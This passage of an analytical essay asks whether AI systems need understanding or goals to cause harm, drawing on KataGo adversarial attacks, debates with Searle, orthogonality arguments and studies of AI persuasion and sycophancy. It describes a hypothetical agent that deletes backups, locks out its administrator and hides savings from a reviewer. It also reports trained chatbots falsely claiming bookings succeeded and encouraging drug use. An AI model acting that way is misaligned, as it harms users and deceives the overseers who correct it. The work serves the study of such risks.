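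Researchers first trained an adversary that beat the Go program KataGo 99.9% of the time when KataGo played without search. It won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. So they trained a new adversary against the corrected version. This one leads KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring.

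KataGo is much stronger than the best human players when it uses 4,096 steps of search per move, but the ring adversary beat it at that setting in 97.3% of 1,000 games. When KataGo used 10 million steps, which take over an hour per move on good home hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before KataGo lost the ring.

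The adversary is weak enough at Go that human amateurs beat it. One member of the team, an expert player, studied its games and learned to use its strategy without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, and he could win even after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose.

KataGo's failure comes from its network, which misestimates the value of the positions its moves lead to. Its search correctly applies the rules of Go, which determine exactly how the board will look after any sequence of moves. A system can therefore predict the immediate effects of its actions perfectly and still lack robust competence.

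Several attempts to repair the weakness have helped only partly. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against a later version of KataGo. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the repaired program, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 steps of search, still by capturing rings.

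*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested this repair again after the developers extended it. A new ring adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 version of KataGo, even though KataGo was using 65,536 steps of search. Another adversary found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and cannot make the recapture it expected. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 steps.

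The researchers also had KataGo and an adversary take turns training against each other for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat every adversary from the earlier rounds. They then trained a new adversary with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the final KataGo, and it won 81% of games against that program at 512 steps. Finally, they built a strong Go program around a different type of neural network to test whether KataGo's type caused the weakness, and ring attacks beat that program too.

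Tseng and colleagues concluded in June 2024 that a robust Go program may be possible but will probably need significant changes in design. The repairs made attacks harder and less reliable, but they did not teach KataGo a general defence. It practised against many examples of the ring attack and still lost to new variations. People find the different versions about equally easy to deal with, and an expert can quickly explain the defence to a novice. This difference is roughly what one would expect if the novice has some grasp of why the ring is in danger and KataGo does not.

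### What brittleness rules out

Defenders of C can accept all of this evidence. They reply that brittleness limits the kinds of harm a system can cause but does not make it harmless. Smallpox was brittle in that it could not get past vaccination, yet it killed people for centuries before the World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980. Brittleness also gives no protection against accidents like the one at Knight, where a change in conditions caused the harm.

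The Go experiments also support this reply. The adversary is a narrow system with no general grasp of Go. It loses to amateurs, yet it beats a program that no human can match in ordinary play. A brittle system can therefore do great damage to a much more capable opponent if it attacks where that opponent is weak, which an attacker with a choice of targets can often do.

Brittleness should matter most when people notice harm and resist it. They could look for a weakness in a hostile system much as the researchers looked for one in KataGo. But they might lack the researchers' advantages. The researchers could practise against a fixed copy for as long as they liked, and they trained the ring adversary with the equivalent of about 2,200 days of work by a single graphics processor, roughly 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Without a deliberate search, the weakness might have stayed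 hidden. Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited it before, although professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019. They also caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so we cannot infer from these results how easily people could defeat other systems.

### How many failures can a system afford?

The comparison with evolution has another weak point, which concerns C3. Natural selection produced the smallpox virus and the cuckoo through an enormous number of failures. Most variants died out, but this did not hold the process back, because it had no deadline and nobody was trying to stop it. An AI system can acquire competence in the same way only if it can fail as often.

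Practice can sometimes substitute for understanding. The Go program KataGo trained for over 15,000 processor-days, which would be more than 40 years on one processor, and losing a practice game did no damage. A model can practice in the same way wherever a computer can score an attempt quickly and then start again, as when the model writes code that has to pass a test or a proof that Lean has to accept. But a system can't practice a whole catastrophe, such as seizing control of a power grid, thousands of times in the real world, because a failed attempt may alert the defenders, who can then change the conditions before the next one.

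KataGo shows that a simulation may not solve this problem. It had a perfect simulation of Go and a huge number of trials, and it still developed a blind spot that amateurs do not share. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is responsible, because an opponent that plays exactly as KataGo does may never lead it into the positions it misjudges. If they are right, the variety of the trials matters as well as their number. Unlike the simulation of Go, a simulated power grid might also differ from the real one in ways its designers had not noticed.

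A system can get around the need for so many trials in two ways. It can practise the parts of a task separately, so an agent might learn to break into computers on test machines even if it can never practise the larger operation. It can also learn from trials that others have already made. Dennett notes that language lets people acquire skills "without tedious trial and error" of their own, and that they can pass on a recipe accurately without really understanding it. Language models train on an enormous amount of human writing, including many such recipes. A model may therefore begin with methods that took people centuries of failure to find, though it still has to apply them in conditions that the people who recorded them never met.

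## Pursuing goals without beliefs or desires

People who fear that an AI system could cause a catastrophe by itself usually imagine one with goals, which the smallpox virus and Knight Capital's trading software lacked. Such a system works towards an outcome and tries another way when people block it. In October 2014, John Searle argued in The New York Review of Books that computers pose no such threat, because they have no beliefs, desires or agency of their own. His article, *What Your Computer Can't Know*, reviewed *Superintelligence*, in which Nick Bostrom warned that machines far more intelligent than people could escape human control and destroy humanity. Searle's argument, D, runs roughly as follows.

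- D1. To set out on its own to destroy us, a computer would need beliefs and desires.
- D2. Only something conscious has real beliefs and desires.
- D3. Computers are not conscious.
- D4. So computers cannot set out on their own to destroy us.
- D5. So there is no real danger that computers will destroy us on their own.

Searle supported D3 with the Chinese Room, which he took to show that running a program cannot by itself produce a mind. He still found it easy to imagine robots that a conscious person had programmed to kill everyone in sight, and he accepted that behaviour is all that matters when a computer flies a plane. But if the fear is of a machine with malicious motives, he wrote, the malice must be real, and "without consciousness, there is no possibility of its being real".

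In *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, Peter Levine sympathetically summarizes Searle's argument that engineers have copied only the information processing of nervous systems, although nervous systems also make animals feel and want things. Levine concludes that the best computers are no more likely than tables and chairs to rise up against us, and that a computer will not object if people change its instructions to stay in charge.

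### Steering without wanting

D4 may well be true if "setting out" to do something requires a conscious desire. Searle's critics object to the step from D4 to D5, because a computer might destroy us without setting out to do so in that sense.

In 2019 the psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, explained purpose as control that responds to the gap between the current state of the world and a goal state. By this definition, a system can have a purpose without being conscious. A thermostat that turns the heating on when a room falls below 20°C and off again when the room is warm enough has a purpose. So does a chess program that picks moves that tend to lead to won games, and so does an agent that has instructions to cut a company's computing costs and a password for the company's account with a hosting firm.

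A thermostat and a chess program differ in how many routes they have to their goals. If someone opens a window, the thermostat can only leave the heating on for longer. If a lamp warms its sensor, it will leave the room cold all winter. A chess program can find routes that nobody planned. The mathematician Olle Häggström describes one in *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?* that scores positions using a set of adjustable numbers. It plays many fast games against versions of itself and keeps the numbers used by the winning versions. It may end up giving a high score to certain pawn structures with both rooks on the c-file, and it will then tend to move its rooks there, although no programmer told it to.

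Häggström calls a machine's apparent desire a "z-desire", after the zombies of philosophy, which behave like people but have no inner life. A chess program may have only a z-desire to double its rooks, but its opponent still has to deal with them. If a chess program can acquire such a z-desire, Häggström asks, why couldn't a superintelligent machine with the goal of making paperclips acquire a z-desire to wipe out humanity?

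He also argues from Searle's own admission that a program might in principle duplicate everything a human brain does, as seen from outside. A person can form new desires, including the desire to wipe out humanity, so the program must be able to form something that leads to the same behaviour. Searle can deny that this is a desire, but unless he takes back his admission, he can't deny that the program would act on it.

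In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2014) argues that Searle is mistaken because the danger of AI lies in what it does. Google has worked hard to make its self-driving cars safe, and it didn't need to suspect them of malice to do so. Hibbard also worries about machines that interfere with the source of approval for their actions, for example by modifying the people who give it. The cost-cutting agent could do something similar on a small scale by altering the company's cost report.

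Searle held that Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, did not literally play chess, because it was not conscious of its queen or of anything else. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, responds by imagining a person trapped on a giant board where Deep Blue steers a robotic knight that can crush people. That person will care which outcomes Deep Blue brings about and how good it is at this, but not whether it meets a definition of "chess player".

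Harm without malice has a simple mathematical form, which MIRI quotes from the AI researcher Stuart Russell. When a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. Suppose the company keeps *b* backup copies of its data. Each costs $100 a month, and the expected monthly loss from missing data is $10,000/10^*b*. The company wants to minimise

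100*b* + 10,000/10^*b*,

which comes to $300 with two copies and more with any other number. The agent's instructions mention only the bill, 100*b*, which is lowest with no copies at all. So it deletes both, and the company's expected cost rises to $10,000 a month. Nothing in the agent has malfunctioned or wished anyone ill.

Levine is right that the agent would not resent new instructions. But if it could predict that new instructions would raise the bills, locking out the administrator would be another way to keep them low. Russell expects any sufficiently capable system to protect its own existence and acquire resources for similar reasons. The thermostat cannot take such actions, and neither can a chess program that can only move pieces on the board.

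Bostrom had expected Searle's objection. He defines superintelligence without taking a position on consciousness, and he adds in an endnote that whether machines could have "true intentionality" (thoughts that are really about something) "seems irrelevant to the concerns of this book". MIRI points out that Searle mentions neither passage in his review.

A better defence of D5 would be that unconscious machines can't be competent enough to be dangerous. MIRI concedes that a machine might need something like human consciousness to plan as well as people do, since nobody knows what consciousness is for. But Searle can't easily use this defence, because he admits that a program could duplicate the behaviour without the consciousness.

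The critics have shown that D5 does not follow from D4, but not that any machine could find and carry out a plan to destroy us. The cost-cutting agent would need information about passwords and the effects of its own commands even to lock out an administrator.

### Dennett's stance and Floridi's agency

Even if an agent has no real desires, it is hard to describe what it does without using the word "desire". Daniel Dennett spent much of his career explaining why. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. One is to apply physics to its parts. Another is to rely on its design, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing what is inside. The third, which Dennett called the intentional stance, is to treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expect it to act accordingly.

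The intentional stance works for a thermostat, which can be said to believe the room is cold and want it warmer, but the thermostat's design is so simple that this description adds nothing. Nobody can follow the millions of calculations behind a chess program's move, so its opponent does best to assume that it wants to win and will notice most threats. Dennett thought that if a system's behaviour is reliably predictable in this way, there is no deeper fact about whether it *really* has the beliefs and desires. He described a programmer who said that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The program's code contained no such rule, but the description was true and useful to an opponent.

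Searle would answer that talk of an AI system wanting something is only a convenient habit of the observer. In a reply to a letter about his review in The New York Review of Books, he called the information in computers and temperature gauges derivative, because it depends on conscious minds. Yet someone who correctly predicts that the cost-cutting agent will target the backups has learned something useful about the danger, even if such talk is only a habit.

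The intentional stance works only if the system is fairly consistent. If an agent pursues savings on Monday and stops on Tuesday for no reason, we can't predict its behaviour by attributing any set of desires to it, and it may be dangerous only in the way that Knight Capital's software was.

Searle was answering a letter from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, whose book he had criticised in the same review. Floridi agreed that digital systems cannot think or know anything. He called them "no cleverer than a toaster", but said they outperform people at more and more tasks, largely because people have rebuilt the world to suit them. Floridi's *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023) extends this argument to language models. Waves and AI systems both change the world, but only AI systems can learn to do so better. Floridi concludes that people have separated the ability to act successfully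 from any need to understand.

Some of his evidence is out of date. In 2023 he listed simple mathematics among the things language models struggle with, but the best ones no longer do. His point about surroundings holds up better. The cost-cutting agent can delete a backup with one line of text because the hosting firm built its service to accept such commands from programs. A much cleverer agent without the password could do less damage.

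Wong (2025) complains that much of the literature, including Floridi's paper, assumes that artificial systems are agents that can act. This matters for responsibility, since it would be odd to blame something that never acts, but it matters less for danger. Dennett would say that the agent wants lower bills, and Floridi would say that it acts without wanting anything, but both would expect it to delete the backups.

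### Two senses of intelligence

Like Searle, the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that Bostrom's case depends on a confusion about minds, but their paper, *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, focuses on the word "intelligence" rather than on consciousness. They reconstruct the case for existential risk, by which they mean a risk of human extinction, as an argument with two premises.

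- E1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
- E2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
- E3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true when read charitably, but that they then concern different kinds of intelligence. E1 concerns general intelligence, which includes all human mental abilities, to a greater degree. E2, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, concerns instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given goal without the ability to judge the goal. If they are right, the argument is invalid.

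Using general intelligence throughout does not seem to repair the argument, because E2 then looks false. People sometimes reflect on their goals and change them. Someone brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could come to see that this was a waste of a life, and a machine that far surpassed people in nearly every domain should be able to do the same.

The alternative is to use instrumental intelligence throughout. Chess programs are already superhuman at finding means to an end, but they threaten nobody because they deal with nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, a chess program would have to consider its electricity supply, or the people who might switch it off. Müller and Cannon call this widening the frame. An adult also widens the frame when she lets a small child win at chess because the point is for both of them to enjoy it. If a machine can widen the frame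 far enough to see that it can't win while switched off, they find it arbitrary to suppose that it would stop before seeing that some things matter more than winning. In the same way, an agent that can work out that an administrator might restore the backups should be able to work out that the backups are worth more than the savings.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent machine could reflect on its goal. But to decide whether another goal would be better, it needs a standard of "better", and until it has decided, its only standard is its present goal. A paperclip maximiser that considers switching to protecting ecosystems will therefore compare the options by how many paperclips each leads to, and will usually keep its present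 goal.

Häggström's paperclip maximiser can still change its goal when the change serves the old one. He imagines a stronger AI that threatens to destroy every paperclip it meets unless the maximiser adopts ecosystem protection as its goal, and offers a permanent heap of 10^17 paperclips if it does. The maximiser switches goals because it calculates that this will lead to more paperclips.

He also rejects the idea that such a machine cannot think certain thoughts. It can consider the statement that killing everyone has negative utility. But if "utility" means games of Go won, the statement is false, and greater intelligence makes a system less likely to accept falsehoods. If "utility" means human happiness, the machine can agree that the statement is true and carry on, because its choices don't depend on human happiness.

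Häggström admits that his argument fails if three claims are all true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and whoever knows them will act on them. He doubts that all three are true but can't rule it out. He also concedes that his argument is slightly circular, since it assumes that a machine could have a stable final goal, such as making paperclips.

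That assumption seems to me to be where the disagreement really lies, but it settles less than either side needs.

Häggström's machine judges every alternative by a fixed goal. He notes that people mostly lack such a goal, and an agent built on a language model may be more like a person in this respect. Its goals might then change on reflection, though not necessarily for the better.

E3 also needs less than E2, because there is a risk as long as some superintelligent systems might have harmful goals and keep them. If *q* is the probability that Häggström's three moral claims all hold, and *r* is the risk if they do not, the total risk is at least (1 − *q*)*r*. Someone who is 80% confident in the claims should therefore still put the total risk at no less than a fifth of *r*. Müller and Cannon themselves acknowledge that purely instrumental AI could do very significant, perhaps even catastrophic,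 damage if people design or use it badly.

### Too clever to misunderstand

Another objection is that a very capable machine, even if it can steer towards goals, would not steer towards the wrong one by mistake. Pinker considers an AI that floods a town because its only instruction was to maintain the water level behind a dam. He calls such stories self-refuting because they depend on an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains "yet so imbecilic" that it makes elementary blunders about what people want.

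- F1. To take over, an AI would have to understand people well.
- F2. An AI that understands people well knows what its makers meant.
- F3. An AI that knows what its makers meant will do it.
- F4. So an AI that could take over will do what its makers meant.

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, offers the most detailed defence. The nanny is an imaginary AI that tries to maximise human happiness by putting everyone on a dopamine drip against their will. Loosemore points out that a superintelligence would know its reasoning was fallible, since its concepts are vague and it has to cut its searches short. Its programmers' protests that they never meant this are excellent evidence that something has gone wrong. To continue, it must treat its conclusion as beyond question while knowing that its reasoning is fallible. Loosemore thinks a machine with this contradiction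 in its design would notice it and redesign itself to be safe.

The usual reply is to reject F3, because it is possible to know what someone meant without being motivated to act on it. Suppose a company pays a contractor a tenth of whatever he cuts from its hosting bill. He may understand that the company wants its backups and still delete them to lower the bill. Similarly, a chess program that could read its opponent's mind would use that information to beat her, even though she wanted to win.

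This also answers the charge of contradiction. If the nanny's choices depend on predicted pleasure and not on what its programmers intended, it can believe that they meant something else, and even that they made a mistake when they built it, and still go ahead without contradicting itself. Loosemore treats "I don't care" as an absurd reply from such a machine, but it is not illogical.

This is awkward for Pinker, because he argues in the same essay that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He uses this point against the idea that intelligent machines would want power, but it applies equally to the idea that they would want what their makers want. He adds that balancing conflicting goals is part of intelligence, but a system can only balance the goals it has, and protecting the people of the flooded town may not be one of them.

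Loosemore proposes making the programmers' intentions part of the goal, through code that checks each plan with them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI whom Loosemore quotes, agreed that such a check was a very good idea but warned that it could go wrong, because a machine with the goal of maximising its programmers' satisfaction might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that has to ask before acting would rewire anyone before asking. He has a point, because a rule that blocks every unapproved action is different from a quantity to maximise. If the cost-cutting agent must get permission for each deletion, it can't start by tampering with the administrator. But if its goal is to collect as many approvals as possible, it might learn to word its requests so that nobody notices their purpose.

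Pinker's other reason not to worry is that people clever enough to build such a machine would test it before giving it control. The PocketOS deletion is a small piece of evidence against this assumption about people.

### What language models add

Loosemore and Pinker were writing about machines that did not exist. Today's language models usually interpret instructions well, including the parts left unstated. A leading model asked how to reduce a hosting bill will normally advise keeping the backups and can explain why. The models learned most of this from human writing, so nobody had to define "backup" or "happiness" in code. It has therefore become much less plausible that a powerful AI would sincerely believe that people want to live on a drip. Loosemore also expected safer systems to be motivated by many weak influences, and a language model's weights are closer to this than to a single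 written goal.

*The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* explains that early work on AI safety allowed for a system that might improve suddenly and unpredictably. Developers would have to fix such a system's goals before it had learned anything, so they could not use its understanding to specify them. Deep networks seem to improve more gradually, at least below human level, so developers can use what a model already knows to specify its goals while it is still weak. Anthropic, for example, has trained models using a model's judgments about which answers best follow a set of written principles.

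Developers may not need to instil a perfect set of values. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that they should aim for systems that follow instructions safely, and that this depends most on the systems being motivated to reject options for "rogue behavior". An agent that reliably refuses to lock out its administrator can be wrong about many other things without causing a catastrophe.

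But language models also sometimes know the right principle and fail to act on it. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that ChatGPT would say that nobody should egg on a person with psychosis, and then egg such people on. This is good evidence against F3, at least as a general rule. It is much weaker evidence that ChatGPT had a rival goal, since a system that behaves differently in different conversations could do the same thing with no stable goal.

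A better grasp of intentions can also make a badly trained system's harmful actions harder to detect. Suppose the cost-cutting agent's training rewarded it whenever a reviewer approved its report. An agent with a poor grasp of people would delete the backups and report it, while one that understood the reviewer well could predict which savings would raise questions and leave them out of the report.

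## Whether persuasion requires understanding

To leave a saving out of its report because a reviewer would question it, an agent has to predict the reviewer's reaction. Persuasion does not always require such a prediction. People copied chain letters for decades, changing a few words by accident or on purpose, and the versions that readers passed on most often became the most common. A letter could become more persuasive this way without anyone knowing why.

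Human persuaders usually know something about the subject, intend to change the listener's mind, and have a model of the listener. This is a world model that predicts what a person will think or do after a given message. A language model might have all three, or it might resemble the chain letter and merely tend to produce text that persuades people.

### What makes a message work

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured how much various advantages help AI persuade people. They had 76,977 adults in the UK talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging two to ten rounds of messages with a model instructed to persuade them. The persuasive effect is the difference between their average final rating and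 that of a control group that had no such conversation. When models were instructed simply to be as persuasive as possible, the effect was 8.34 points.

Telling the models to provide facts and evidence raised their persuasive effect to 10.60 points. Two instructions that call for more attention to the listener did worse than the simple one: presenting the case in terms of the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, in which a canvasser draws people out about their own experiences. Larger models did somewhat better, with a gain of 1.59 points for a tenfold increase in the computing power used in initial training. But two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were the same size and differed only in their later training were 3.50 points apart.

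Personal data helped least. The researchers gave some models the participant's first rating and a written explanation of it, and trained others on this information plus nine other facts, such as age and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no version added more than one point. If persuasion depended on a detailed model of the individual, this information should have helped more.

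A model without a personal file on the listener could still respond to their views, because people reveal them as they argue. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message, perhaps because the models adapted their replies or because a conversation has room for more arguments.

Other evidence on tailoring is mixed. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about the people it was talking to. It also describes large studies in which tailoring had little benefit over a strong generic prompt. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals for donations raised more than generic ones in one experiment but not in the other. Appeals tailored to the wrong person consistently did worse than generic ones, so having a bad model of the listener may be worse than having no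 model.

A model of listeners in general was more useful. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.32 points for open-source models and raised a small one from about 6 points to about 9. The predictor counts as a narrow world model because it estimates the effect of an action. But it only had to learn which replies tend to precede a change of mind, not why.

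Knowledge of the subject seems to help mainly by supplying things to say. Conversations with more checkable factual claims were more persuasive, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but when the newer version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Such a system needs a lot of relevant and plausible material, but it may not need to explain the subject or know which of its claims are true.

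### Experts, voters and fading effects

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled human persuaders. These included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and the models shifted them by 4.6 points more. Later, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, but it still persuaded people more than they did.

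The models lost their advantage only when the researchers held them to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Their replies had averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Under these limits, the models tied with the coached debaters, and the number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

This suggests that the models were more persuasive because they made more claims, and other results from the experiments fit that explanation. Human persuaders who relied mainly on stories, their partner's values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts. Participants also seemed unable to spot false claims, since their sense that their partner had made things up had almost no correlation with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

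The advantage also held when people were donating real money. In one experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a professional canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and talking to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

But these effects fade. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The participants were also paid volunteers. The policy conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and it is unclear how many people would argue with a chatbot for that long in ordinary life.

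A study of elections found smaller shifts. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025), Hause Lin and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with a model that supported one of two leading candidates. More than 2,300 people took part in the experiment on the 2024 US presidential election. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, about six minutes with a model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That was roughly four times the average effect of political adverts tested in 2016 and 2020. About a third of the effect lasted more than a month, according to notes on the paper. Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants knew the model would try to persuade them, and that the effect might not carry over to real political environments.

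A 3.9-point shift in how warmly people rate a candidate is not a 3.9% shift in the vote. But the effect only has to last until polling day, and a small one could decide a close race if the campaign reached enough people, though getting them to listen may be harder than persuading them.

### How training on approval selects manipulation

In these experiments, a person told the model to persuade. Training can also produce manipulative text when nobody wants it. Suppose a chatbot's replies are 99% honest and 1% flattering. Users approve of half of the honest replies and 90% of the flattering ones. The developers then retrain the chatbot to imitate only the replies that users approved, and they repeat this many times. Each round multiplies the ratio of flattering to honest replies by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, so after *n* rounds the ratio is

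(1/99) × 1.8^*n*.

After eight rounds, more than half of the replies are flattering, and after sixteen, more than 99% are. The developers wanted satisfied users, but the algorithm only made approved text more common. If they had used time spent chatting instead of approval, the same process would have made replies that kept people talking more common.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced this effect with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly updated a small safety-trained model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from language models that played the users. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error. Users could not see the error and tended to give bad ratings when told about it, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another setting,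 users described a temptation such as drug use, and the chatbot learned to encourage them.

The model learned to give encouragement even when only 2% of users rewarded it, and it went on giving the other users appropriate advice. Such a small minority can have this effect because a model's reply depends on the text before it, so training can push its replies to different kinds of user in different directions. To respond differently, the model must detect signs of which kind of user it is talking to. Training on approval can therefore create a rough model of the listener without anyone intending it.

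The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The false confirmations stopped, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. Standard tests for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, often missed the changes that training had caused.

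It is unclear whether the trained models intended to manipulate anyone. When the researchers had one write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and it quite often described manipulating users for their own benefit. That might be evidence of intent, but a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reaches an answer, and Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion. A customer with no ticket is in the same position whether or not the model intended to manipulate them.

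OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 unintentionally led the model to validate doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of the main reward. Some testers had thought the model seemed slightly "off", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, but the company launched it because users had rated it well.

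### Delusions and self-harm

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI. Their main charge is that the company claimed without basis that harmful products were safe (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They allege that ChatGPT has encouraged paranoia and delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and promoted, assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They cite the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to increase engagement and make users dependent. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with parents, authorities or friends (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

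These are allegations. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI says that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it will keep adding safeguards. The company also told Levy that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. Even with an average that low, a few of them could be using it very heavily.

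Private lawsuits make similar claims. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported seven lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide and harmful delusions even when they had no earlier mental health problems. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) concerns Allan Brooks, a 48-year-old entrepreneur in Ontario who had used ChatGPT for nearly two years for emails and other work. It alleges that in May 2025 the chatbot exploited his vulnerabilities and induced delusions, though he had no history of mental illness. OpenAI had begun to withdraw the sycophantic update before then, so the update may not be the cause even if the allegation is true.

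A complaint gives one side's account, and cause and effect are hard to separate in such cases. Someone who is becoming unwell may seek out a chatbot because it agrees with them. The chatbot might then make the illness worse, or the conversations might just be a written record of it.

Even if the allegations are true, the chatbot did not need a goal of persuading the user. The user states a belief, the chatbot repeats it with more detail and confidence, and the user's next message builds on that reply. Each reply only has to fit the message before it. A system that could predict where the conversation was heading might do less harm, if its training also led it to act on that prediction.

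The persuasion experiments are a poor guide to the size of this danger because they measure how one short conversation changes the average person's opinion of a policy. Even if the average effect is small or temporary, a few people who return to the chatbot every day could still be severely harmed.

### Wary targets

Human listeners make persuasion easier by cooperating. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses a game to test persuasion when the listener does not cooperate. The persuader knows nine facts about the effects of three proposals and wants the target to choose proposal A. The target knows only some of those facts and initially prefers C. Two of the facts it lacks would make it choose A, but two others would make it choose B, so telling it everything fails.

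Suppose a persuader picks *n* of the nine facts at random, possibly repeating some. Its chance of success is

(7/9)^*n* × [1 − 2(6/7)^*n* + (5/7)^*n*].

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts. The bracket is the chance of then including both useful facts from the remaining seven. The result peaks at only 7.5%, with six facts.

To do better, the persuader has to find out what the target knows and wants. In some games the researchers told the persuader this, and in others the persuader had to ask. They tested human persuaders and o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, on three kinds of target. One was a program that always made the best choice given its information, answered questions truthfully and volunteered nothing. The other two were people playing a role with assigned values and people making decisions based on their own values.

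| Target | Human persuaders, target's views hidden | o3, views hidden | Human persuaders, views revealed | o3, views revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational program | 29% | 6% | 22% | 65% |
| People with assigned values | 34% | 51% | 35% | 66% |
| People with their own values | 37% | 43% | 54% | 94% |

When the target was a rational program, o3 used a description of the target's mind better than people did, but it failed when it had to obtain that description itself. It asked fewer questions than the human persuaders and revealed about twice as many facts. When the targets were people playing a role, it asked almost no questions and still succeeded about half the time. Moore and colleagues calculated that what it told those people would have convinced the rational program in only 2% of games. People tend to volunteer what they want, and they may go along with the persuader when they have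 nothing at stake.

The experiments with human targets were small, with as few as 18 games in one condition, and o3 might have failed against the program because it planned poorly rather than because it modeled minds poorly. Newer models might also do better. Even so, the results suggest that a system can persuade cooperative people without working out what they think, but may not be able to persuade a listener who reveals nothing about their thinking this way.

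A wary person would be even harder to persuade than the rational program, which treats every fact it receives as true. A wary person checks claims, asks the same question twice and consults a colleague. None of these experiments tested whether a system could deceive someone like that for weeks. To do so, it would have to keep its story consistent and track what the person believes and could find out, which requires a detailed, regularly updated model of the listener but not conscious understanding.

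A deceiver can often avoid wary people. A fraud ring that uses a model to write to a million strangers can ignore the sceptics and pursue whoever replies. But a deceiver can't do this when it has to persuade one particular person, such as the administrator who must approve a deletion. Sending that person dozens of claims might even backfire, because each one gives them something to check.

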